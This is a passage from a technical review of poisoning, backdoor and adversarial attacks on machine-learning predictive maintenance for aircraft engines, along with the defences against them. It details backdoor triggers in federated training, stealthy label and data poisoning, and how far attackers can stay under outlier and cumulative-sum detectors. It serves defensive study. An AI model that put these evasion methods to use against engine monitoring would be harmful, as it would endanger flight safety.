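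In contrast, the earlier paper *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reported that a similar detector, trained on data from a water treatment test plant, resisted all ten poisoning attacks tried. The two results suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the detector and on how much the attacker needs to change it. Neither gives a success rate that would apply to an aircraft engine.

Some systems store past training examples and reuse them at every update, so one corrupted example can affect every later version of the model. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which deals with computer networks, describes such systems.

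Robust fitting, which limits the influence of unusual records, would help in the vibration example. Engineers could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a measure based on the typical distance from the median. If the healthy readings follow a bell curve, the 50 flights at 1.6 would then raise the threshold only to about 1.32, and all 150 false flights in the table would raise it to about 1.38. The detector would still catch the fault at 1.45.

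Engineers could also compare each new threshold with the one calculated from the original, trusted flights. This would expose a slow drift that looks harmless at each step. But vibration also rises as a healthy engine ages, so a threshold that never moved would eventually cause false alerts. Someone has to decide how much of the change in the threshold is due to normal wear.

### Wrong fault and repair labels

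Maintenance records contain many errors even when no one has tampered with them. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026), a large language model reviewed 16,316 maintenance records from wind turbines. It changed the recorded maintenance type in 3,997 of them (24.5%) and found too little information to assign a type in another 2,065. Some of the changes may be wrong, but a few deliberate errors would be hard to notice in a log like that.

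Diagnoses can also be wrong. According to *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021), analysts are more likely to misjudge a fault's severity than its type. An analyst may order a replacement for a part with only a minor fault, which makes the part look close to failure in the record. Rombach, Michau and Fink warn in *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models* (2020) that neural networks can memorise such mistakes, and that the data used to check a fault detector often contain mistakes too.

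Aviation may be better or worse than wind power in this respect. *The record is part of the task* (2026) reports that there is comparatively little research on aviation maintenance records, and that poor records often reduce a model's accuracy without anyone noticing.

Someone could corrupt labels without access to sensor data. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives as examples a compromised labelling tool and a data provider's employee who can edit only the label fields.

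A few false labels can stop a model from reporting a fault, because faults are rare in the training data. Suppose a classifier reports a fault when more than half of the most similar past cases were faults. If the records contain ten similar cases, all of them faults, an attacker has to relabel five to stop the report, compared with 500 if there were 1,000 such cases. If those ten cases were the only examples of the fault among 100,000 flight records, the five false labels would be 0.005% of the data.

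The rarity of failures also makes the damage hard to measure. In a test set of 20,000 records with ten failures, a model that misses all ten is still 99.95% accurate. Engineers should therefore measure the detection rate for each type of fault. With only ten cases, however, a single miss lowers that rate from 100% to 90%, which could easily be chance. If the attacker has also relabelled failures in the test set as healthy, a model that correctly detects them will appear to raise false alerts.

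The part itself is the best evidence against a false label. An airline can compare the label with the workshop's measurements, photographs, list of replaced components and invoice, and an attacker would have to alter all of these to match the label. This check works better for healthy parts labelled as failed, because failure records are few enough for engineers to examine every one. Failures labelled as healthy are harder to find because they are scattered among a huge number of genuine healthy records. If there were five among 100,000, a random audit of 1,000 records would have only about a 5% chance of finding any. A better approach is to look for parts that mechanics replaced soon after the database listed them as healthy.

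### False records that look like ordinary noise

Many defences assume that poisoned records look unusual. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack against that assumption. It applies to regression models, such as predictors of remaining useful life. Their program adjusts false records to maximise

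α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

Damage is the retrained model's error on clean data. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the attacker gives to damage relative to concealment. Calculated risk is lowest for records about one standard deviation above or below the line that fits the clean data. These records fall within the normal scatter, but enough of them on one side will pull the line towards them.

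The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim used. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. They also attacked neural networks. They mention aircraft engine monitoring as a use of regression, but none of the data came from aircraft.

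They tried three established defences. TRIM repeatedly picks the records that best fit the model and trains on those. Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes records that have an unusual influence on training. Even when the attacker did not try to avoid detection, some of these defences helped only while less than about 15% of the training data was false. When α was 0.1, which made avoiding detection the attack's main aim, most defences made the model less accurate than no defence at all. As false records shift the fitted line, genuine records begin to look like outliers and the defence discards them.

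Concealing the attack reduced the damage, which grew as α increased. The experiments measured damage as normalised squared error, which doesn't convert directly to engine cycles, but a rough calculation indicates the scale. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average label for engines with similar readings. If an attacker adds 15 cycles to 20% of the labels, predictions rise by about 3 cycles, which would seldom change a maintenance decision. An attacker could do more harm by concentrating the changes on engines close to failure. If those engines supply a tenth of the records, adding 15 cycles to 5% of all labels would corrupt half of theirs and raise their predictions by about 7.5 cycles.

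Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean. It fits a line with a band of uncertainty, which widens when false records conflict with genuine ones, and rejects records outside the band. In an artificial example, TRIM began to let false records through when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had supplied the number of false records. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%. Its advantage was clearest when more than 20 to 30% of the data was false. Few attackers could falsify that share of an entire fleet's records, but they might be able to do so for the records of one rare fault.

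An older defence, DUTI, uses a small set of trusted records to find the training examples that do the most harm. It performed well in the linear regression tests, except on the house-price dataset. An airline could build a trusted set from engines that a workshop has taken apart and measured. This would be expensive, and the set would contain few examples of the rarest faults.

### Data and models from suppliers

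A supplier's data can contain any of these false readings or labels. A supplier that delivers a finished model could also hide a backdoor in its parameters, and the buyer would have no false records to find. An airline might retrain the last few layers on its own clean data to suit its fleet, but NIST describes backdoors designed to survive such retraining.

The closest published backdoor experiment on a stand-alone fault detector comes from electricity supply. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a model that detects voltage faults in a simulated power grid. They made small changes to data from normal operation and kept the correct "no fault" label. The model learned to associate the changes with normal operation, so adding them to data from a real fault hid the fault. The attack worked when 10% of the training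 data was altered. On clean data, the backdoored model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 87% for a model without the backdoor.

An audit of the labels would not reveal this attack, because they are all correct. But the attacker needed deep access to the training process, because Jean and Kuniyilh generated the changes with a second neural network that they trained together with the fault detector. A company that builds models for airlines would have this access, but a repair shop that only sends in reports would not.

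Provenance records document where each reading, label and model came from and who has changed it, which helps when someone alters data in transit or in storage. They can't stop a dishonest supplier from signing a false repair report, but they let an airline find all the records from a supplier it no longer trusts, remove them and retrain the model.

### One dishonest airline in a shared model

Federated learning lets airlines train a shared model on data from many fleets without showing competitors their engine data. Each airline trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and returns the result for another round. Since the coordinator never sees the airlines' records, it can't screen them or compare them with workshop findings.

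In the experiment by Mitra and colleagues, each of the four simulated airlines had 50 training engines. Two airlines had engines from FD001, which has one type of fault, and two had engines from FD003, which has two. The model predicted each engine's remaining life and whether it was within 30 cycles of failure.

To plant the backdoor, one airline altered 30% of its sensor windows, roughly 7.5% of all the training data. In each window, it set the latest temperature at the high-pressure compressor outlet to 3.5 standard deviations below average and labelled the engine healthy, with 125 cycles left. In separate tests, dishonest airlines reversed the fault labels, or reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten.

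The researchers compared plain averaging with other ways to combine updates. One takes the median for each parameter. Another, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The first five rows show root-mean-square errors in cycles. The last row shows the percentage of windows from engines near failure that the model reported as healthy when the pattern was present.

| Attack | Averaging | Median | Krum |
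|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| One airline reverses fault labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| One airline reverses and enlarges its updates | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Two airlines reverse and enlarge their updates | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| One airline plants a backdoor | 16.9 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Missed alerts caused by the backdoor | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

An error of 84 cycles would be obvious, so the airlines would probably stop using the model. The backdoor raised the error by only 0.3 cycles, well within the normal variation between training runs.

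Krum was the best of these defences against the backdoor. Without an attack, however, the model trained with Krum had an error of 18.7 cycles, no better than the average of 17.9 that the airlines achieved by training alone, so an airline would have gained no accuracy by joining.

The result with two dishonest airlines is also weaker than it looks, because they attacked at the same time but calculated their updates separately. With four participants, Krum picks an update from the closest pair, so if the two airlines agreed to send identical updates, it would pick theirs every time.

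Mitra and colleagues tried letting each airline keep its own final layers and share only the rest of the model. This improved accuracy but didn't reliably protect against the backdoor, which was in the shared part. When the pattern was present, the honest airlines' models missed an average of 63% of failing windows, with a range of 14 to 100% across training runs. Adding Krum reduced the miss rate to 2.8% but made predictions about 1.8 cycles less accurate.

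With six airlines, the single attacker had less influence, and the backdoor's success rate under averaging fell to 45.8%. On FD002 and FD004, where the engines fly in six operating conditions, it rose to 99.9%. The median barely helped, lowering it to 92.6%. Krum lowered it to 16.1%, but its error was 27.3 cycles, compared with 20.0 for averaging. Real fleets fly in far more than six conditions, so these defences might do worse on them.

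The attacker did not try to get around Krum. Mitra and colleagues cite another attack that changes only a few layers of a model and imitates honest updates. It succeeded up to 97% of the time against several defences, including a version of Krum.

There is little other evidence. Mitra and colleagues found two earlier C-MAPSS studies with malicious participants, each testing one kind of attack against one new defence. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (Landau, de Pater and colleagues, 2025) studied shared training on the more realistic N-CMAPSS data, but its unreliable participants were honest airlines with noisy data.

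### Looking for a backdoor before using the model

A trusted test set can reveal general damage, and some targeted errors if it contains enough examples of the targeted fault. It won't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the pattern that triggers it. Mitra and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on deliberately altered windows, but engineers don't know which pattern to try.

Engineers could search for a pattern this simple by trying every possibility. A window of 30 cycles and 17 sensors has 510 readings. Replacing each in turn with a very high and a very low value takes 1,020 tests per window, which a computer can do quickly for a small model. Patterns that involve two readings require more than 500,000 tests, and small changes spread across the whole window, like those in the power-grid attack, have far too many combinations to test. NIST describes methods that reconstruct a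 likely pattern from the model itself, but these generally assume that the pattern always appears in the same place.

Aircraft data could make a backdoor easier or harder to use. Mitra and colleagues chose the size of their temperature drop because it worked, and had no in-service readings to check whether it was physically plausible. They also put the low reading only in the newest cycle of each window. To hide a fault for ten flights in a row, an attacker would have to falsify ten readings, and the older ones would remain in the window. They did not test whether the backdoor would still work with several low readings in the window, or whether an engineer would notice a worn compressor that seemed to be running cold.

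With a backdoor, an attacker might need only one false reading per flight, instead of the hundreds needed for ordinary false data injection. An attacker who only wants an airline to miss a rare fault could leave the live readings alone and relabel a handful of repair records. Engine researchers have studied relabeling less, and an airline would find it harder to tell from a clerical error.

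## Can the model itself be made harder to fool?

Engineers can retrain a maintenance model to resist the attacks included in its training data. Few studies have tested whether it resists an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it. In 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues ran that test on a retrained engine model, and the attacker succeeded on 48.5% of sensor windows.

### Training on altered readings

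Adversarial training adds altered readings to the training data on purpose, with correct labels. In the standard method, engineers repeat four steps:

1. Take a batch of sensor windows from engines whose remaining life is known.
2. For each window, calculate the change within the perturbation limit that most increases the model's current error.
3. Keep the true label. If the engine had 20 cycles left, the altered window keeps the label 20.
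4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on the altered windows, usually along with the originals, then start again.

Engineers have to recalculate the changes each time because every adjustment to the model alters its weak points. In symbols, they look for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all windows, of

max (f_θ(x + δ) − y)², with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the window, δ is the attacker's change, y is the true remaining life and f_θ is the model's estimate.

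In the toy life predictor with 1,120 weighted readings, the largest error an attacker can cause is

|ŷ − y| + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₁₂₀|)

The second part is the 22.4-cycle shift calculated earlier. Halving every weight would reduce it to 11.2 cycles, but would also halve the model's response to genuine wear. Wear that should lower the estimate by 60 cycles would lower it by only 30. Adversarial training balances a smaller shift against a weaker response to wear, so the model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a paper on machine learning outside maintenance, adds that this loss is most likely when the model has already seen plenty of data.

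The method also takes more computing. An ordinary training update requires one gradient calculation per window, and a 100-step attack adds 100 more. The extra computing is manageable for the small networks used on C-MAPSS, but it could be a burden for a manufacturer that often retrains large models on fleet data.

The protection depends on which attacks the engineers include in training. If they train the toy model only against changes to three of its 14 sensors, training reduces the weights for those three and may increase the other weights to compensate. An attacker who alters the other 11 sensors could then do more damage than before. Step 3 also relies on correct labels, so adversarial training does not protect against poisoned labels.

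### Turbofan models before and after retraining

*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) reported the main early test of adversarial training in predictive maintenance. The team, which included Mode and Hoque, used the same 37 FD001 engines as Mode and Hoque's gradient attacks. It retrained a CNN, an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards.

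The networks were tested against four attacks that could change each reading by up to 0.3. Two were the one-step and iterative methods from the earlier work. The other two started from random points near the true readings, and the stronger one tried 30 such points and kept the most damaging result.

Kundu and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their own version, approximate adversarial training. Approximate adversarial training averages the gradients over batches of altered windows and replaces the network's weights with values from a fitted quadratic curve, which makes the weights slightly inexact. The table gives the RMSE in cycles, and "attack" means the strongest of the four attacks.

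| Network | Original, no attack | Original, attack | Ordinary training, attack | Approximate training, no attack | Approximate training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 45.38 | 8.68 | 8.08 | 8.51 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 42.38 | 7.01 | 6.03 | 6.91 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 40.56 | 7.03 | 5.90 | 6.91 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 5.81 | 41.03 | 7.00 | 5.95 | 6.84 |

Retraining removed nearly all of the attack's effect and raised the error on unaltered data by only 2 to 4%. The approximate version did better than the ordinary one by less than 0.2 cycles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

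Kundu and colleagues describe the improvement as "up to 54X", but this compares only the error the attack added. For the CNN under the iterative attack, the added error fell from 20.12 cycles to 0.37, while the total error fell from about 28 cycles to 8.3, a factor of 3.4. The figures for the undefended networks also vary within the paper. The CNN's error under the strongest attack is given as 45.38 cycles in one place, but calculating it from two of the tables gives 41.5 and 38.9.

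Protection was best when the training attack matched the test attack. With ordinary training against changes of up to 0.3, the CNN's error under the strongest attack of that size was 8.68 cycles. Against the same attack, the error was 9.62 cycles with a training limit of 0.1 and 9.38 with a limit of 0.7. The team tested only types of attack that it had also used in training.

One result suggests the tests were too easy. With a limit of 1.3, the strongest attack caused an error of 82.89 cycles in the original GRU but only 8.05 in the retrained one. The paper's charts show readings on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tests used that scale, an attacker who could change each reading by up to 1.3 could turn any window into any other. They could give an engine with 10 cycles left the exact readings of an engine with 110, and a model that is accurate on healthy engines would be wrong by about 100 cycles.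 Retraining couldn't prevent that, so 8.05 cycles couldn't be the worst-case error.

A likely explanation is that the team reused changes calculated on the original networks. Their published procedure generates all the altered windows before retraining begins and doesn't recalculate them as the network changes. They don't report whether they recalculated the test attacks after retraining. They also suggest that the approximate version works partly because an attacker may not know about the approximation. An adaptive attacker would know about it and would calculate the changes on the retrained network.

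### Hard disks and wind turbines

Later studies tried the same defence on other machines. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial training with layer-by-layer hardening, using records of household electricity consumption and of failing hard disks. After each normal training update, layer-by-layer hardening disturbs the gradients in every layer of the network and then makes a second update.

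Adversarial training worked better than layer-by-layer hardening on both datasets. The hard-disk model predicted remaining life with an error of 0.07 days, which the strongest attack raised to 0.36. After adversarial training, the error under that attack was 0.013 days, compared with 0.08 and 0.27 for the two versions of hardening. Against the weakest one-step attack, both versions of hardening were slightly worse than no defence. The adversarially trained model was also more accurate than the original was without any attack, so some of the improvement probably came from the additional training. Krishan and colleagues used the same two types of attack in training and testing.

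Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, used 11 months of records from a working 3-megawatt turbine in southern Ireland to predict faults 30 minutes ahead. Only 1.1% of the records showed faults, so the team added artificial examples until faults made up half the data.

The attacks altered the wind-speed reading in 40% of the test data. A scaling attack multiplied five consecutive readings by the same factor, and a pulse attack multiplied single readings. Tusher and colleagues retrained each model on data that contained both kinds of attack with a factor of 1.6. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions under attacks with a factor of 1.8. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

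| Model | No attack | Scaling, original | Scaling, retrained | Pulse, original | Pulse, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.3 | 80.3 | 93.7 | 80.2 | 93.7 |
| Random forest | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| XGBoost | 99.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 96.1 |

Retraining restored almost all of the LSTM's accuracy. It also restored the tree models' accuracy under scaling attacks, but made almost no difference under pulse attacks. This is odd, because both attacks multiply a reading by the same factor and the tree models appear to judge each record separately. Tusher and colleagues conclude that retrained XGBoost stayed above 98.9% even under severe attack, but they report 96.1% under pulse attacks and under a mixture of pulse and scaling attacks.

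They also tried cleaning the readings with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, which rebuilt each sequence before the LSTM used it. This limited the damage, keeping accuracy at about 89% under the strongest attacks, but it lowered accuracy without an attack from 94.3% to 90.1%.

The team also tested the models on a kind of error they had not seen in training, random amounts added to the wind speed. The retrained tree models stayed above 98% and the LSTM above 90%, which is some evidence of protection against unfamiliar errors. But all three kinds of false data followed fixed rules, and none was calculated to exploit the model. The turbine results therefore apply to crude false data injection and are little evidence of how the models would perform against an adaptive attacker.

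### Deleting readings at random

A defence can also make the model's response unpredictable. Zhou, Canady and colleagues tried this in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (2020), using an LSTM trained on FD001. Their software deletes some of the readings at random, fills the gaps with an autoencoder, and then makes a prediction. It does this ten times and averages five of the predictions, choosing the five lowest if attacks tend to push the model's estimates up.

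In a second version, Zhou and colleagues grouped the sensors by engine component, such as the high-pressure compressor or the fan. The software deletes more readings from sensors that closely follow others in the same component, because an attack is likely to push their readings in the same direction.

They also tried training the LSTM with random noise added to the readings. The table gives the average error in cycles under a 50-step gradient attack. The limits are fractions of each sensor's range, and the deletion rate is 40%.

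| Defence | No attack | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 47.1 | 73.1 |
| Noise in training | 16.6 | 65.4 | 100.6 |
| Random deletion | 18.4 | 35.8 | 61.5 |
| Deletion guided by engine structure | 19.1 | 23.5 | 59.0 |
| Noise in training and guided deletion | 20.7 | 26.8 | 39.6 |

Training with noise alone made the model easier to fool. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a model trained on them learns little about changes that all push the prediction the same way. However, combining noise with guided deletion gave the lowest error at the larger limit. When the attacker tried only to raise the predictions, which could hide a failing engine, the combination reduced the error at that limit from 75.3 cycles to 36.4.

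The combination also raised the error without an attack by more than half, from 13.4 cycles to 20.7. An airline would get less accurate predictions on every flight, even if it was never attacked. During an attack, the error would still be nearly 40 cycles, which is too large for most maintenance decisions.

Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model, but did not describe an attack that accounts for the random deletions. An adaptive attacker could average the gradient over many different deletions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already used this method to defeat randomised image classifiers in 2018, in a paper that Zhou and colleagues cite. The defence is therefore probably weaker than the 2020 results suggest.

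### Ensembles and simpler models

An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, helps only if the models have different weaknesses. Averaging the two toy life predictors used earlier to explain transfer cancels out the 20% of weights with opposite signs, reducing the largest possible shift from 22.4 cycles to 17.9. An attacker who knows about both models still keeps 80% of the effect. Kundu and colleagues cite an earlier maintenance study in which an ensemble resisted white-box attacks, but they point out that the study did not test attacks transferred from other models.

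Simpler models sometimes resist attacks better than neural networks do. Before any retraining, XGBoost lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy under the turbine attacks, while the LSTM lost 14. A decision tree only compares readings with thresholds, so once a false reading has passed the highest threshold, increasing it further has no effect. But a reading just below a threshold needs only a tiny change to cross it, and the random forest in Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's bearing experiment raised many false alerts under attack.

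The turbine and bearing attackers did not design their changes for tree models. An adaptive attacker could target these models without gradients, by trying many small changes and keeping those that move the output in the desired direction. A simpler model may well be sensible for other reasons, such as accuracy or ease of checking, but these experiments don't show that it works as a defence.

### What can engineers prove?

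Failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) covers methods for this kind of search, which look for small disturbances that have a large effect on a prediction.

A guaranteed robustness bound is a proof that no change within a stated limit can move the model's output outside a stated range. Because it covers every such change, it also holds against an adaptive attacker. If engineers could prove that no permitted change moves an estimate by more than 10 cycles, an airline that removes engines at an estimate of 30 remaining cycles could remove them at 40 instead. No attack within the limit could then hide an engine whose unaltered estimate was 30 or less, but each engine would lose up to 10 cycles of useful life.

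For the toy model, the bound is exactly 22.4 cycles. A neural network is harder to bound because the effect of each reading depends on the others. Verification software starts with the range of values each reading could take and calculates the range of possible results after each layer. It usually overestimates these ranges to save time. If the final range is acceptable, the proof is valid. If it is too wide, the model may be easy to fool, or the calculation may have been too rough.

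Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) computed such bounds for a turbofan model in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, with discouraging results. They analyzed a network with 17 inputs over 30 cycles, using 100 consecutive time steps from one FD001 engine, and counted a step as robust if every possible prediction stayed within 10 cycles of the true remaining life.

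| Readings that could change | Robust steps out of 100 | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading of one sensor | 13 | About 1 second |
| All 30 readings of one sensor | 8 to 13 | 33 to 108 seconds |
| Latest reading of every input | 13 | About 10 seconds |

The largest permitted change was 1% of a sensor's average value according to the paper's text, or 5% according to its table of results. With one reading altered, the number of robust steps stayed at 13 however large the change, so the altered readings probably did not cause most of the failures. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network predicted the true remaining life poorly, and a prediction already wrong by more than 10 cycles fails the test without any attack.

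They left out changes to all inputs over all 30 cycles, because the calculation took too long and sensor noise is unlikely to affect every input at once. That omission is reasonable for noise, but the gradient attacks on C-MAPSS alter every reading the model uses.

Collins Aerospace has encouraged work on the problem by giving an annual contest for verification software three networks that predict remaining life. They appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The robustness tasks allow 2 to 16 inputs to change by 5 to 40%. This could represent a device that alters one sensor for up to 16 cycles, but 16 inputs is far fewer than the 1,120 readings in the attacks on 80-cycle windows.

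Engineers can also train a network to reduce its provable worst-case error. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), a network estimated the amount of fuel injected into an engine. Changes of up to 1% in one sensor's readings and 0.1% in another's raised its average error from 6.6% to 43.8%. After training the network this way, the researchers could guarantee an average error of no more than 16.5% under the same limits. A similar guarantee for a turbofan life predictor would be much stronger evidence than the RobustPdM results, but it would be harder to obtain for a window with hundreds of readings.

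A robustness proof covers only changes to the sensor data up to a set limit. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) treats that limit as a kind of contract, in which the network tolerates a certain sensor error and the sensor designers have to keep the error below it. An attacker can make larger changes. A proof for changes of up to 1% would not cover the turbine attack that multiplied wind speed by 1.8, or an intruder who replaces a failing engine's readings with a recording from a healthy one. In the second case, the model could give the correct answer for the readings it received, so the airline would need another way to detect that they came from the wrong engine.

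## Can false data be caught before anyone acts on it?

Software can catch many false readings, but a check that stops crude tampering may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. In tests on simulated engines, a statistical outlier detector stopped every attack of one fixed design. Attacks redesigned to avoid that detector caused false alerts on half of the healthy sensor windows. ConfGuard, a system that compares each prediction with the engine's own recent history, cut that share to 4.6%.

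| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Values that no working sensor would give | Any false value inside the range |
| Related sensors | A change to one sensor that doesn't fit the others | Changes to several sensors that fit together |
| The other engine | Readings that don't fit the day's weather or load | A worn engine made to look like its companion |
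| Physical engine model | Readings that the engine could not produce | A false trend that resembles wear |
| Outlier detector | Unfamiliar combinations of readings | Changes calculated to stay under its threshold |
| Message authentication | Messages forged or altered on the way | False readings at the source, and changes after arrival |
| History of predictions | A sudden change in predicted life | Changes smaller than its tolerance |

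### Ranges, related sensors and the other engine

The limits in a range check are wide because they have to allow for every normal flight, from a cold cruise to a full-power take-off on a hot day. The 0.02% offsets that Mode and colleagues added to three sensors were designed to stay within these limits. Engineers can set narrower limits for each phase of flight and restrict how much a reading may change from one flight to the next. A replayed recording of a healthy flight would still pass, because it contains real readings from normal operation.

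Comparing sensors allows tighter limits than a range check. Suppose exhaust temperature varies by 60 °C between flights, mostly because of weather and load, but software can estimate it to within 10 °C from fuel flow, shaft speed and outside temperature. A reading that is 30 °C too low could pass the range check but would fail the comparison. Engineers call this kind of estimate analytical redundancy, and *Analytical redundancy modeling of onboard sensors for engine parameter estimation* (2026) uses flight data to apply it to engines.

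When three sensors measure the same thing, software can pick out one whose readings suddenly diverge from those of the other two. But Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* warns that several sensors can share a problem, so agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct. An attacker with access to all the related sensors could make them agree on a false reading.

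The two engines on a twin-engine aircraft fly through the same air at nearly the same power. A hot day affects both, so its effect largely disappears from the difference between their readings. In *Improved Engine Health Monitoring Using Full Flight Data and Companion Engine Information*, Volponi and Tang (2016) used this comparison on data from the whole flight, including periods when engine power is changing, to try to find faults sooner than they could with averaged snapshots of steady flight.

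Comparing two engines on the same aircraft is better at finding faults than tampering. If a worn engine runs 15 °C hotter than the other, an attacker who hides the wear by lowering its temperature reading 15 °C also makes the two engines' readings agree. Raising a healthy engine's reading creates a difference, but it looks just like wear. The comparison is more likely to catch an attacker who replays a recording from another day, because the weather won't match, or who makes calculated changes that cause the difference between the engines to jump up and down from flight to flight.

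### Comparison with a physical engine model

A physical engine model calculates what the sensors should read at a given altitude, airspeed and power setting. In *Aircraft Engine On-Line Diagnostics Through Dual-Channel Sensor Measurements*, Kobayashi and Simon put such a model in the engine's electronic controller to provide a third value for sensors that already have two channels. If channel A reads 600 °C, channel B reads 620 °C and the model gives 602 °C, channel B is probably faulty. A second paper with the same main title describes an enhanced system that adds a Kalman filter, which combines the model's forecast with each new reading to improve the estimate.

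If both channels read 620 °C, the model can't show whether someone has altered the readings or the engine has worn and now runs hotter. Engineers have to update the model as the engine ages, and a false trend that resembles ageing could mislead them.

A controller on the engine checks the readings before they leave the aircraft, so it can't detect changes an intruder later makes in a ground database. To catch those changes, the airline would have to repeat the comparison just before the maintenance model uses the data.

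### Why a detector for broken sensors may miss an attacker

Engineers have been developing ways to recognise sensors that drift, freeze or fail for decades. In *Application of a Bank of Kalman Filters for Aircraft Engine Fault Diagnostics*, Kobayashi and Simon (2003) ran several Kalman filters side by side, each designed for the failure of one sensor or actuator. When a part fails, only the filter designed for that failure fits the data, which identifies the part. More recently, *A comprehensive framework for real-time sensor fault detection, isolation, and inference* (2026) uses an autoencoder to detect faulty sensors in turbojet data.

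These methods rely on faults having a recognisable form. A broken sensor's errors aren't coordinated with those of other sensors, but an attacker can change many readings at once and choose values that fit a healthy engine. All the filters might then fit the data.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, pointed out that fault detectors had mostly looked for constant offsets or random errors with a known distribution, whereas an attacker can send any sequence of values. They calculated how much harm an attacker could do without triggering an alarm, using a simulated chemical reactor as an example. They compared a check on single readings with a cumulative-sum check, which adds up evidence over time.

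Suppose r is the difference between a reading and its expected value, in standard deviations. A single-reading check that raises an alarm when r² exceeds 9 lets an attacker keep every reading almost 3 standard deviations too high for as long as they like. The cumulative check keeps a running total S, which it updates after each flight:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + r² − b)

If b is 2 and the alarm threshold is 10, readings that are 2 standard deviations too high add 2 to the total on each flight and raise an alarm on the sixth. To avoid an alarm indefinitely, the attacker has to keep each reading within about 1.4 standard deviations (the square root of 2). The cumulative check cuts the size of the change an attacker can make undetected by about half. But the reusable perturbation that Basak and colleagues designed changed one compressor temperature by only a tenth of an ordinary jump between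 flights, so it could still easily stay within the limit.

An attacker may also know the detector's physical model and calculate changes that fit it. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) tests a second detector against such changes and against replayed recordings. The detector uses TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from its past readings, without any other information about the equipment, and a large prediction error raises an alarm.

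In simulations of a power grid, the TimesFM detector reliably caught the calculated changes that the detector based on the physical model missed. It caught replays as well as that detector did, or better. These results are a good reason to use two dissimilar checks, but the simulated attacker didn't know about the TimesFM detector, so the tests don't show what happens when an attacker is trying to evade both.

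A simple comparison with past flights would expose some replays. Sensor noise almost never repeats exactly, so if 14 sensors match an old flight to the last decimal place, someone has probably copied the data. An attacker could defeat this test by adding fresh noise to the copy.

### Statistical outlier detection

An outlier detector is an anomaly detector used to look for tampering. It needs no engine model or examples of attacks. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) tested two outlier detectors on C-MAPSS. It condensed each sensor window into 37 features, including averages, ranges and measures of irregularity, then mixed in windows altered by a one-step gradient attack.

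The better detector, local outlier factor, flags a window if it has far fewer similar windows around it than its nearest neighbours do. Gungor and colleagues scored both detectors by F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and gives more weight to catching attacks. Local outlier factor averaged 89%, compared with 63% for the other detector, a one-class support vector machine. It scored 100% on FD001, the simplest subset, and 80% on FD004, the most complex. These scores somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best results.

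The detector determined which of two life predictors handled each window. Flagged windows went to a model hardened by adversarial training, and the rest went to an ordinary model, which is more accurate on unaltered data. In the best case, this arrangement was 64.6% more robust than the ordinary model alone and 52% more robust than the hardened one.

The scores fell when attacks were rare. On FD003, local outlier factor scored 98% when 20% of the windows were false, but 78% when 1% were. Real attacks would be far rarer than that. GE Aerospace handles 114 million flight records a year, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise more than a million false alarms.

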